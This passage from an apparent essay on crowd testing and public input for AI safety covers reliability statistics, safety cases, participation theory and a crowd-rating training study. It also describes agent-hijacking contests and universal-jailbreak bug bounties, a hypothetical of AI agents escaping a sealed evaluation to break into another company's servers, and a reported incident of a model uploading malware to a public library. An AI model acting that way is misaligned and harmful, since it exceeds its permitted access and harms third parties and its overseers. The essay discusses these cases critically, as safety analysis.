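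Organisers could limit the length of messages, vary the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but sharing a model could lead all the agents to make the same mistakes. In the experiment with people, every agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, 101 agents checking a technical claim would be worth about two and a half independent votes.

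The experiments measured how people felt about each process and how much influence agents had, but satisfaction is a weak substitute for measuring whether the resulting budgets would make AI safer. In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated debates, the agents wrote policies in words instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed so readily that every debate ended at the first opportunity. Researchers could test whether representatives improve a group's judgement by using all three processes to review a technical proposal with planted faults and counting the faults found under each.

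## Why safety-critical systems need more than crowd testing

Catching most of the planted faults in a proposal shows that reviewers are good at finding faults, but not how often a hospital's dosing software will harm a patient. That requires an estimate of the software's failure rate, and showing that the rate is very low takes far more testing than most people expect, even when the software passes every test.

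### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on any one trial with probability p, that the trials are independent, and that n of them in a row show no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out failure rates that would have made the run very unlikely. By convention they draw the line at the rate that gives it a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

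p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Participants in Gray Swan's 2026 contest made about 270,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and thousands succeeded. If none had, and the attempts had been ordinary independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 270,000, or 1 in 90,000. At that rate, a system handling a million requests a day would fail about 11 times a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 270,000 trials without a failure can't establish that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ 270,000, or 1 in 57,000.

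Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to conclude from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Some statisticians object that the rule ignores what people knew before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", and that a cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a hospital has run 30,000 tests of its old infusion pump and 3,000 of a new one, all without a failure. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a manager who relied on these bounds would keep the old pump, even if engineers had excellent reasons to think the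 new one safer. A candid analyst would start with a range of plausible failure rates based on similar pumps, then update it with the test results.

That is good advice for pumps, which have a long record. For a new language model, experts' starting estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand, and a developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to choose a low one. The rule of three doesn't require a starting estimate.

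### Reliability too high to test

The number of clean trials a tester needs grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Here are the figures for some requirements, at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| A reactor's shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| A driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do (77 reported injuries per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
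| A driverless car kills people no more often than human drivers do (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The two driving rates are US figures for 2013 from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and it would pass the test only if nobody died in that time. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance.

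Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, the testers would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

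Commercial fleets have since driven far more than the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had covered by 2015, but more miles alone don't show that the cars are safe. The safety engineer Philip Koopman calls the RAND report dated, though his reasons make safety harder to demonstrate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update or change in the streets may invalidate earlier experience. The human benchmark also varies widely with conditions, so a company can choose a flattering one. And a low overall rate of harm can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, such as from passengers to cyclists.

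For aircraft software, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

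In practice, programmers fix each fault as they find it. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to estimate how long this process would take to make a program reliable enough. One of the programs failed on 98% of inputs after the programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the last bugs cause failures so rarely.

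Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers on different teams may misread the same line of the specification. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could show that failures are independent at the reliability levels safety-critical systems need. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They would then assume the failures were independent and think the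 system hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

In the same year, 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate,

chance of t more hours without failure = T ÷ (T + t)

where T is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. To leave a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, T has to be about ten billion hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

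These results concern extreme reliability, and testing is much more useful below that level. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing the reactor's 30,000 demands is feasible. Butler and Finelli found that testers could even check a very slow system against the aircraft target. If the system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is only 16 days. The wait is short because the system receives inputs so rarely, an advantage that doesn't extend to an AI agent answering thousands of requests an hour.

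### Why a clean crowd test proves less

An operational profile is the mix of situations a system encounters in real use and how often each occurs. The rule of three applies to trials drawn at random from that profile, but crowd testers choose what to try.

Suppose that 2% of the requests to a hospital's dosing assistant concern children with kidney disease. It gets one in 500 of these wrong and never makes a mistake on anyone else, so its overall failure rate is

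0.02 × 1/500 = 1 in 25,000

A crowd makes 270,000 attempts, but only ten of them involve such a child. The chance that the crowd sees no failure is (499/500)¹⁰, or about 98%. Somebody who applied the rule of three would then claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 90,000, but the true rate is almost four times that. If the attempts had followed the operational profile, about 5,400 would have involved these children, and the crowd would have seen about 11 failures on average.

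Crowd testing can also overestimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use. About 3% of the attempts in Gray Swan's 2026 contest succeeded, but the participants were writing attacks, so this doesn't mean that 3% of ordinary emails will hijack an agent. With malicious users, there may be no stable failure rate, because a thousand people may be using an attack the day after one person discovers it by luck.

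Crowd attempts also depend on one another, because people vary an approach that nearly worked or copy one from a friend. The 270,000 attempts came from 464 people. In the extreme case, if each person's attempts all succeeded or failed together, they would amount to 464 trials, and a result with no successes would give a bound of 3 ÷ 464, or about 1 in 155. The correct bound would lie somewhere between that and 1 in 90,000, the bound for fully independent attempts. That range is too wide to be much use to a hospital.

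Then there are failures that nobody notices. If testers recognise only a share s of the failures they cause, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (n × s)

so testers who miss half the wrong doses need twice as many trials. As lay people's verdicts on medical answers showed, s can be very low when a wrong answer reads well. The bound also applies only to the version they tested. If the developer changes the model halfway through the contest, the earlier attempts are evidence about a model that no longer exists.

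A developer can avoid some of these problems by drawing real requests at random, with patients' consent and their names removed, and paying qualified reviewers to check the answers. This is a good way to test a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. Although it employs many people, it is a statistical test and lacks the freedom to explore that makes an open contest worthwhile.

Freedom matters because a contest can refute a claim of safety even when it can't support one. A search that finds nothing is only as informative as it was likely to find something. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a dangerous fault exists. If the search had an 80% chance of finding it, a clean result reduces their estimate to

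(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the search had only a 5% chance of finding the fault, the estimate falls to about 49%, so the testing adds almost no evidence. Organisers can roughly estimate this chance by planting known faults and counting how many the crowd finds, but they learn little about the kinds of faults they would never have thought to plant.

### When the fault is too dangerous to publish

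Open testing works best when everyone can see the faults and check the repairs. That openness is reasonable for faults such as invented legal citations. But if someone finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, publishing the prompt before the developer has a fix would let anyone get the same explanation.

OpenAI runs bounties for this kind of fault on restricted terms. They seek a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model past its safeguards on every question in a dangerous set. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025), announced in July, offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got past the safeguards on all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025), which opened the following month, had similar terms but also required the prompt to avoid triggering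 moderation.

Anybody could apply to these programmes, but OpenAI admitted few people. It invited vetted biology testers and reviewed applications from others, and a confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from 23 April, kept these conditions and cut the questions to five. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made it a continuing private programme on 9 July, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement.

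OpenAI invites applications publicly but keeps the testing closed. I expect most people would accept that for this hazard, since each extra tester is one more person who may learn something dangerous. However, vetting by affiliation and experience favours people who already look like experts, and might well have kept out the Melbourne lawyer who did so well on Gray Swan's Arena. Confidentiality also means that outsiders can't tell whether hundreds of capable people tried and failed or a dozen people spent an afternoon on it. OpenAI could publish the number of testers, their hours and how many successful prompts still worked after the repair, without revealing the prompts.

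Some harms also cannot be undone. A developer can correct a wrong summary the next day and apologise, but if a fault helps someone release a pathogen or shuts off a city's water treatment, the first report may arrive after the damage is done. Even an ordinary fault keeps doing harm while people deal with the report. At 11 failures a day, a fault that takes five days to confirm and fix will cause another 55 failures. Where the harm could be irreversible, the developer needs enough evidence before release to decide whether to release at all.

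A named person in the company or the regulator's office also has to make that decision, accept the risk that remains after crowd testing, and answer for it. Volunteers can't do this because they haven't seen the design, they may leave whenever they like, and no regulator could hold 2,244 convention visitors accountable for missing a fault.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers in several industries justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They describe the system and its conditions of use, list the hazards, and state how much risk from each is tolerable. They then break the main claim into smaller ones until a reader can check each one against evidence such as a test, an analysis of the design or a record of past operation. They also state their assumptions and what the operator will monitor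 after release.

Breaking a claim down can bring it within reach of testing. Suppose the hospital decides that a wrong dose may reach a patient at most once in a million recommendations. Testing this directly would take three million clean trials. Instead, the hospital could put a simple dose limiter between the model and the pump and make two claims:

- The model recommends a wrong dose at most once in 10,000 times, which takes 30,000 clean trials.
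- The limiter misses at most one wrong dose in 100, which takes 300.

Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, with about a hundredth of the testing. (Each claim has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.) But the second claim has to hold for the errors the model makes. If the model and the limiter both read a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, they will fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. The hospital therefore needs evidence about how the two are built as well as test results.

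A crowd can help with some parts of such a case much more than others:

| Part of the safety case | What outsiders can add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Situations the designers didn't think of | A systematic search by engineers |
| Assumptions | Examples that contradict them | Corrections and new tests |
| Tolerable risk | The views of people who bear it | A limit set by somebody with authority |
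| Failure rates | Little, unless trials follow the operational profile | Random tests and analysis of the design |
| Monitoring | Reports of harm and near misses | Usage figures and investigation |

A small contribution can probably matter most when it challenges an assumption in the safety case. Suppose the safety case relies on a nurse checking any dose the limiter flags. If a night nurse reports that her ward gets 200 alarms per shift and that everyone presses "accept", that check can no longer be counted as protection. She needs no statistics to show this, and a thousand more clean trials of the model would not make up for the missing check.

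Public views on tolerable risk can also change the engineering. In Britain, operators often have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing them further would cost far too much for what it achieves. Ashmore argues that measuring software reliability helps to show this. Engineers can estimate, for example, that a second limiter would prevent one overdose in ten years at a cost of $2 million. Patients should have a say in whether that is too much, because the answer depends on values.

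The people who write safety cases usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because those responsible had already assumed the aircraft was safe. The reliability of a safety case depends on how hard someone tries to find flaws in it, which is another reason to show it to people with no stake in approval.

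### What reports after release can tell

Some faults will appear only in use, so the monitoring part of a safety case relies heavily on reports from the public. In car safety and medicine, such reports have served for decades as warnings of possible problems.

Drivers in the United States can send complaints about suspected defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which uses them to help decide what to investigate. Suppose it receives 60 complaints about the brakes of one model, which has a million cars on the road, and 30 about another, which has 100,000. The second model has half as many complaints but five times the rate, at 30 per 100,000 cars compared with 6. Comparing the rates assumes that both sets of owners are equally likely to complain, and a television report about one model could quickly change that. Many events also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give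 a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382, so about half of all crashes are missing from the reported figure.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with doctors' and patients' reports of side effects. They don't know how many people had a side effect without reporting it, and often have only a rough idea of how many took the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to say how common a side effect is. For a side effect that never appeared in trials, the preferred method is the rule of three. Under this rule, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, so the label may make the side effect sound much more common than it is.

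A company that runs an AI model on its own servers may have records of what people asked it. If a nurse reports that the model gave a wrong dose for a child with kidney disease, the company can search those records for similar requests, have a pharmacist check a random sample of the answers, and estimate how often the model gets the dose wrong. Developers can't do this for models that people download and run themselves, and users may reasonably object to a company keeping their medical conversations for this purpose.

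### Would experts be enough?

To measure reliability, a developer should spend its whole budget on experts, because crowd testing reveals little about failure rates. Experts know the design, can sign confidentiality agreements and can work on one problem for months. They can also run the random tests that a safety case needs. The record of open contests contains no evidence against this approach.

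The argument for relying on experts is weaker when the task is finding hazards. Experts prepared the Nimrod safety case, which missed serious hazards. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers worked separately but still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Ten more experts with the same training may therefore add less than one person who uses the system in an unusual way.

A developer's own specialists can also miss what its system is doing. For example, AI agents being tested in a supposedly sealed-off cybersecurity evaluation might get out and break into another company's servers. The specialists may be looking only at the evaluation's scores, while the other company sees an intruder in its network. That company could well announce the attack days before the developer traces it to its own agents.

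That would justify listening to outsiders, but hardly to crowds. The other company would notice because it was under attack, not because many people were looking. It also could not establish alone whether the developer's agents were responsible, because the developer would hold the records of what they had been doing. A developer that tests agents with access to real networks would do well to publish a contact that any affected organisation can reach at once, and to check its own agents' activity as soon as somebody reports an attack.

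## Being consulted and having power to decide

If AI agents attack a company's network during a test, the company can warn their developer but can't order it to stop the test. Most outsiders who contribute to AI systems likewise supply facts or opinions, and the developer decides what to do with them. This hardly matters for a fault report that engineers can confirm, but it matters more when a developer says the public helped write its model's rules, because that suggests the public had some control over them.

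### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein advised the US housing department on how residents of poor neighbourhoods could take part in rebuilding them. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked participation schemes by how much power they gave residents.

On the bottom two rungs of Arnstein's eight-rung ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win support for their plans or to correct residents' supposed failings. The next two are informing, in which information goes only from officials to residents, and consultation, in which officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them. On the fifth rung, placation, residents may advise but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein calls these last three rungs tokenism. Residents first gain real power in a partnership, where they can negotiate. Above that, they hold most of the seats on the deciding body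 (delegated power) or run the programme themselves (citizen control).

In the driverless taxi example, the city informs residents if it publishes the braking threshold, and consults them if it polls them before setting it. It shares the decision if its engineers and a residents' panel have to agree on a threshold. If the city chooses alone but the panel can block its choice, the panel holds a veto. A veto belongs near the top of the ladder because the city needs the panel's consent, even though the panel can't set a different threshold itself.

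Arnstein also noticed that survey answers depend heavily on who sets the questions. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. She thought they might have ranked these lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. She accepted that the ladder is a simplification, since a full one might need 150 rungs and both residents and officials disagree among themselves.

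### Where AI exercises stand

Whether people have power over an AI system depends on who sets the questions, who edits the answers, who can reject the result and who can check that the developer complied.

| Exercise | Set the questions | Edited the answers | Could refuse the result | Could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Polis vote, 2023 | The organisers, though participants added statements | The organisers | Anthropic | Anthropic, which trained and tested the models |
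| OpenAI's ranking study, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a model's help | OpenAI | OpenAI, and outsiders who test its public models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude and Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic | Nobody, since Anthropic named no specific change |
| Māori language recordings, 2018 | The Māori community | The Māori community | The Māori community | The Māori community, which kept the recordings |

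The two later company exercises were consultations. The Polis vote is harder to classify, because participants' votes largely determined what went into the experimental constitution. But Anthropic alone decided whether any of it would reach a product, and it says one principle in Claude 3's constitution came from the exercise.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how members of a Māori community recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they didn't want outsiders' products to shape the future of the language. They could refuse because they held recordings that developers needed. People who answer a company's survey have already handed over their answers by the time the company decides what to do with them.

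Experts whom a company invites to comment seem closest to placation, because the company still makes the final decision. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity*, more than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document is not a constitution in the legal sense of one "flowing from the governed". Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes Anthropic's own decision-making processes the final authority. The comparison with placation is imperfect, since law professors are not the powerless residents Arnstein had in mind.

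### The legitimacy argument

The argument for asking the public has three premises:

1. The default behaviour of AI systems affects everyone.
2. People should have a say in what governs them.
3. Public input gives them that say.

OpenAI reported over a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. AI also affects many people who never open a chatbot, such as the pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi. But many rules don't affect everyone to the same degree. For example, how a model writes love stories concerns its users far more than anyone else.

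*Position* (2025) proposes a "right to AI", which would entitle every person and community affected by AI to shape, critique and govern it. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are effectively writing the rules of American life without citizens' input. A newspaper's editorial line also affects its readers, but few people think readers should vote on it, since they can buy another paper. The case for treating AI as a form of government is stronger where people have no such choice, as with patients whose doses are suggested by software or pedestrians who share the road with driverless taxis.

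The idea that public input gives people a say is the weakest premise when the company may set the results aside. A useful test is whether the model would behave differently if the public had answered the opposite way. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that is true of its 80,508 interviews. OpenAI adopted some proposals from its study, so those participants had influence, but their input was only advice because OpenAI's own reviewers prevailed wherever they disagreed with the participants.

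Democratic governments also consult people without promising to obey them, but those people have remedies that participants in a company's consultation usually lack. A US agency, for example, may reject most of the comments it receives on a proposed rule, yet a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection, and voters can replace the politicians in charge.

### Participation without power

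Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisers use public involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last meaning a long partnership that benefits both sides. Their deeper objection is that consultation helps because it draws on knowledge of a particular place, while a technology company makes money by selling the same product in many places. Advice from nurses in one hospital becomes less useful as the software spreads to wards that work differently, and consulting each new ward costs money that the company had hoped to save.

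*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar difficulties inside companies, based on interviews with nine practitioners from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners valued participation but said it was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it and companies had little reason to publish what they learned. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that the companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect.

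Twelve interviews are too few to represent a whole industry, and these took place before the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises in the table. Many interviewees were already interested in the subject, which probably made companies look more active than they were. Even so, most could not say much about participatory work at their own organisation.

Groves and colleagues also used Arnstein's ladder to sort the methods that interviewees mentioned, with surveys at the bottom, crowdsourcing in the middle and citizens' juries near the top. But the type of method is a poor guide to how much power participants have. A company that can ignore a citizens' jury has only consulted it. Even a survey could settle a question if the company had committed beforehand to follow the result.

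Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, support participation but think it has limits that better methods would not remove. Participants in a private exercise are there by invitation and lack the rights that citizens of a democracy have against those who govern them. Exercises run by companies therefore "cannot stand in for democratic politics". They also warn that companies can take over the results of genuine cooperation. For example, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages, organising themselves and voting on their agendas, but companies with more data and computing power could still earn most of the profit from their work.

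### Crowd work as labour

The same worry applies to raters and testers, whose contributions improve a product that somebody else sells. Sloane and colleagues argue that much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay, as when people label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Paid work can be exploitative too. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that was important to the development of image recognition, relied on more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. Birhane and colleagues add that researchers have extensively documented abuses in this kind of work, which is concentrated in poor countries.

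Open contests pay little on average, and the prizes usually go to a minority of participants. DEF CON's 2024 event paid out about $15 per participant for two days, and Gray Swan's 2025 prize fund came to about $86 per participant for a month.

Many contestants take part for fun, practice or reputation, and it isn't unfair to leave them unpaid. Payment can also attract junk submissions, as the maintainers of curl suspected. But these points are less persuasive for someone who spends hours rating disturbing answers to pay the rent. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, offering an alternative to people who refuse, and paying those who agree. Fair pay would settle the complaint about labour, but it wouldn't give raters the power to refuse a rule. Members of a panel could hold a veto even if they were unpaid.

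### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimation, and that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions. In his view, they would also use so many resources that they caused injustices, and would create moral problems by overlooking things that matter. He thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it, and would rather make the public administration that already makes collective decisions more democratic.

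His argument about duplication is good where a competent regulator exists. Aviation authorities already set failure limits, and a separate public vote on them would leave manufacturers answering to two authorities. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since no US agency approves a model's behaviour document. Supporters of new institutions also point to public distrust of existing ones, and an article in Tech Policy Press reports that Americans have little trust in them to manage AI. That is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that people would trust a new body more.

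Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to the sceptics more generally by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Some of the disagreement arises because "democratising" has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits and public influence over its governance. These can conflict, because a public with influence over governance might choose to restrict access.

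Himmelreich argues that participation requires too much, while Birhane's team argues that it achieves too little. Both arguments suggest that, for safety-critical systems, accountable public institutions should set the limits and company consultations should at most inform them.

### Rejecting a popular preference

Suppose 70% of a hospital's nurses and patients want staff to be able to switch off the limiter that blocks extreme drug doses, because its alarms waste time. The developer would be right to refuse if switching it off pushed the rate of wrong doses above the agreed limit. A majority can't accept that risk on behalf of the patient who gets the wrong dose, and the developer will have to answer for the harm. Misuse is another good reason to refuse. *Democratising AI* gives the example of an AI tool that people could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons, and concludes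 that access for everyone may not always be desirable.

But a developer can also use "safety" as an excuse to ignore answers it dislikes. To justify a refusal, it should publish the consultation's result beside its own decision, name the hazard, and show that the proposal would breach a limit it had already announced. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can examine it. The developer should also say what would change its mind and look for a safer way to address the complaint. Here the nurses have probably found a real fault, and the developer could reduce false alarms without letting anyone switch off the limiter.

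When the public wants a stricter limit than the developer does, safety is seldom a good reason to refuse. A stricter rule can sometimes be dangerous, for example if it stops a chatbot from telling a parent what to do about a poisoned child. More often the developer's reason will be cost or convenience, and the developer should say so.

### Frazier's council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes giving citizens actual authority. His "People's AI Constitution Council" would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans who together resemble the population. After three months of briefing on AI, they would serve for two years and choose three documents setting out how AI models should behave. AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit documents for consideration. A company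 that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three chosen documents. It could refuse and give up the contracts, or sell other customers a model trained to a different standard.

The council would hold delegated power over a limited choice, since it could select documents but not draft them in the first place. Frazier contrasts this with Facebook's earlier experiment of letting users vote on some of its policies, which failed because few of them voted. A lottery avoids that problem, though it can leave out small groups. In a simple random draw, the chance that none of the 100 members belongs to a group making up 2% of the population is

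0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so patients with an uncommon condition might have nobody on the council who knows what they need.

The main safety provision is a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It would analyse the candidate constitutions to ensure that none lacked key components or posed undue risks, evaluate models trained on them, and recommend a review when AI capabilities changed. Testing models as well as documents is the best part of the plan. But Frazier says that CAISI would not select constitutions, and doesn't explain what would happen if the council preferred one that CAISI considered dangerous. If CAISI could exclude it, officials could veto the citizens' choice. I think they should have that power, provided they publish their reasons and can use it only for hazards defined in advance.

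Frazier calls these constitutions "very effective", which is too generous for safety-critical use. Anthropic concedes that Claude doesn't always follow its constitution. The Harvard Gazette describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's hard constraints. A federal hospital would therefore need evidence about its own dosing system, whichever constitution the supplier had chosen. Frazier's own advice that lawmakers should regulate outcomes supports writing that requirement into the contract.

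He also expects technology to make large-scale public deliberation practical. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) is more cautious, finding that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably across deployments. The council could meet without such tools, but it would depend heavily on its briefings, which experts from government and industry would compile. Companies would then be helping to inform the people who choose their rules, so critics of those companies should also write part of the material.

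Two changes would make Frazier's plan safer. First, all three constitutions should contain the same safety limits, because companies could choose among them and the least strict would otherwise set the minimum for everybody. Second, CAISI should be able to suspend a dangerous provision immediately, with the council voting within a few weeks on whether to restore or replace it. The plan lets CAISI reconvene the council and suggest amendments if a constitution becomes inadequate, but gives it no power to act in the meantime.

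## Whether crowd input has made AI systems safer

A citizens' council with real power over AI models could still choose rules that don't make the models safer. Finding out whether public input improves safety requires measuring changes in harmful behaviour or in harm itself, but most projects measure something easier.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a hospital consults patients about its dosing assistant. The consultation could succeed at four levels: patients approve of the process, the hospital adds a rule that the assistant must ask about kidney disease before it suggests a dose, the assistant asks nearly every time in tests, and fewer patients receive a wrong dose. The last is the result that matters. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, because the assistant may fail to follow the rule or busy nurses may click past the question.

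The results from earlier exercises sort as follows:

| Level | Results |
|---|---|
| Participants approve | Fairly high satisfaction with discussing AI policy directly, and somewhat less with sending an AI agent |
| A written rule changes | A disability-rights principle for Claude 3, some amendments to OpenAI's Model Spec, a warning on OLMo's model card |
| A model behaves better on tests | Less stereotyping by the model with the public constitution, higher scores after training on a panel chosen by lottery |
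| Fewer people are harmed in use | Not measured in any of these exercises |

If a tester reports a fault and the developer repairs it, the system may become safer even if the tester hated the process and no document changed.

Test results need the most careful interpretation, because a model can improve for reasons unrelated to public input. The developer may have used more data, spent more money or started from a better model. It may also have chosen which suggestions to adopt, in which case its own judgement contributed to the improvement.

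### Training on 27,375 ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how crowd ratings change a model's behaviour. The 1,095 participants were recruited online, with 563 living in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven did not say). Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from an "uncensored" model, without the usual safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad answers.

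People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, with 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating.

The researchers then trained seven open models on these ratings, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used direct preference optimization, which makes the better-rated of two answers more likely relative to the worse-rated one, without a separate scoring model. They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to score each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which includes rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups. Two experts checked 50 answers, and GPT-4o-mini's scores for toxicity and emotional awareness agreed with theirs 85% of the time on average.

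The main comparison was between ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

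The amount of data could explain part of the difference between methods. Keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings for the 1,761 answers gives a developer about three times as many ratings as reducing them to one per answer. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 260 answers, and that method did worst. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

A more likely reason majority voting did poorly is that three raters choosing from five possible scores often produce no majority. If they choose 1, 3 and 4, the software picks one of those scores at random, whereas an average uses all three. That would also explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers should use all the ratings they collect, but weaker evidence for protecting minority views, because an average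 can also hide a minority's ratings.

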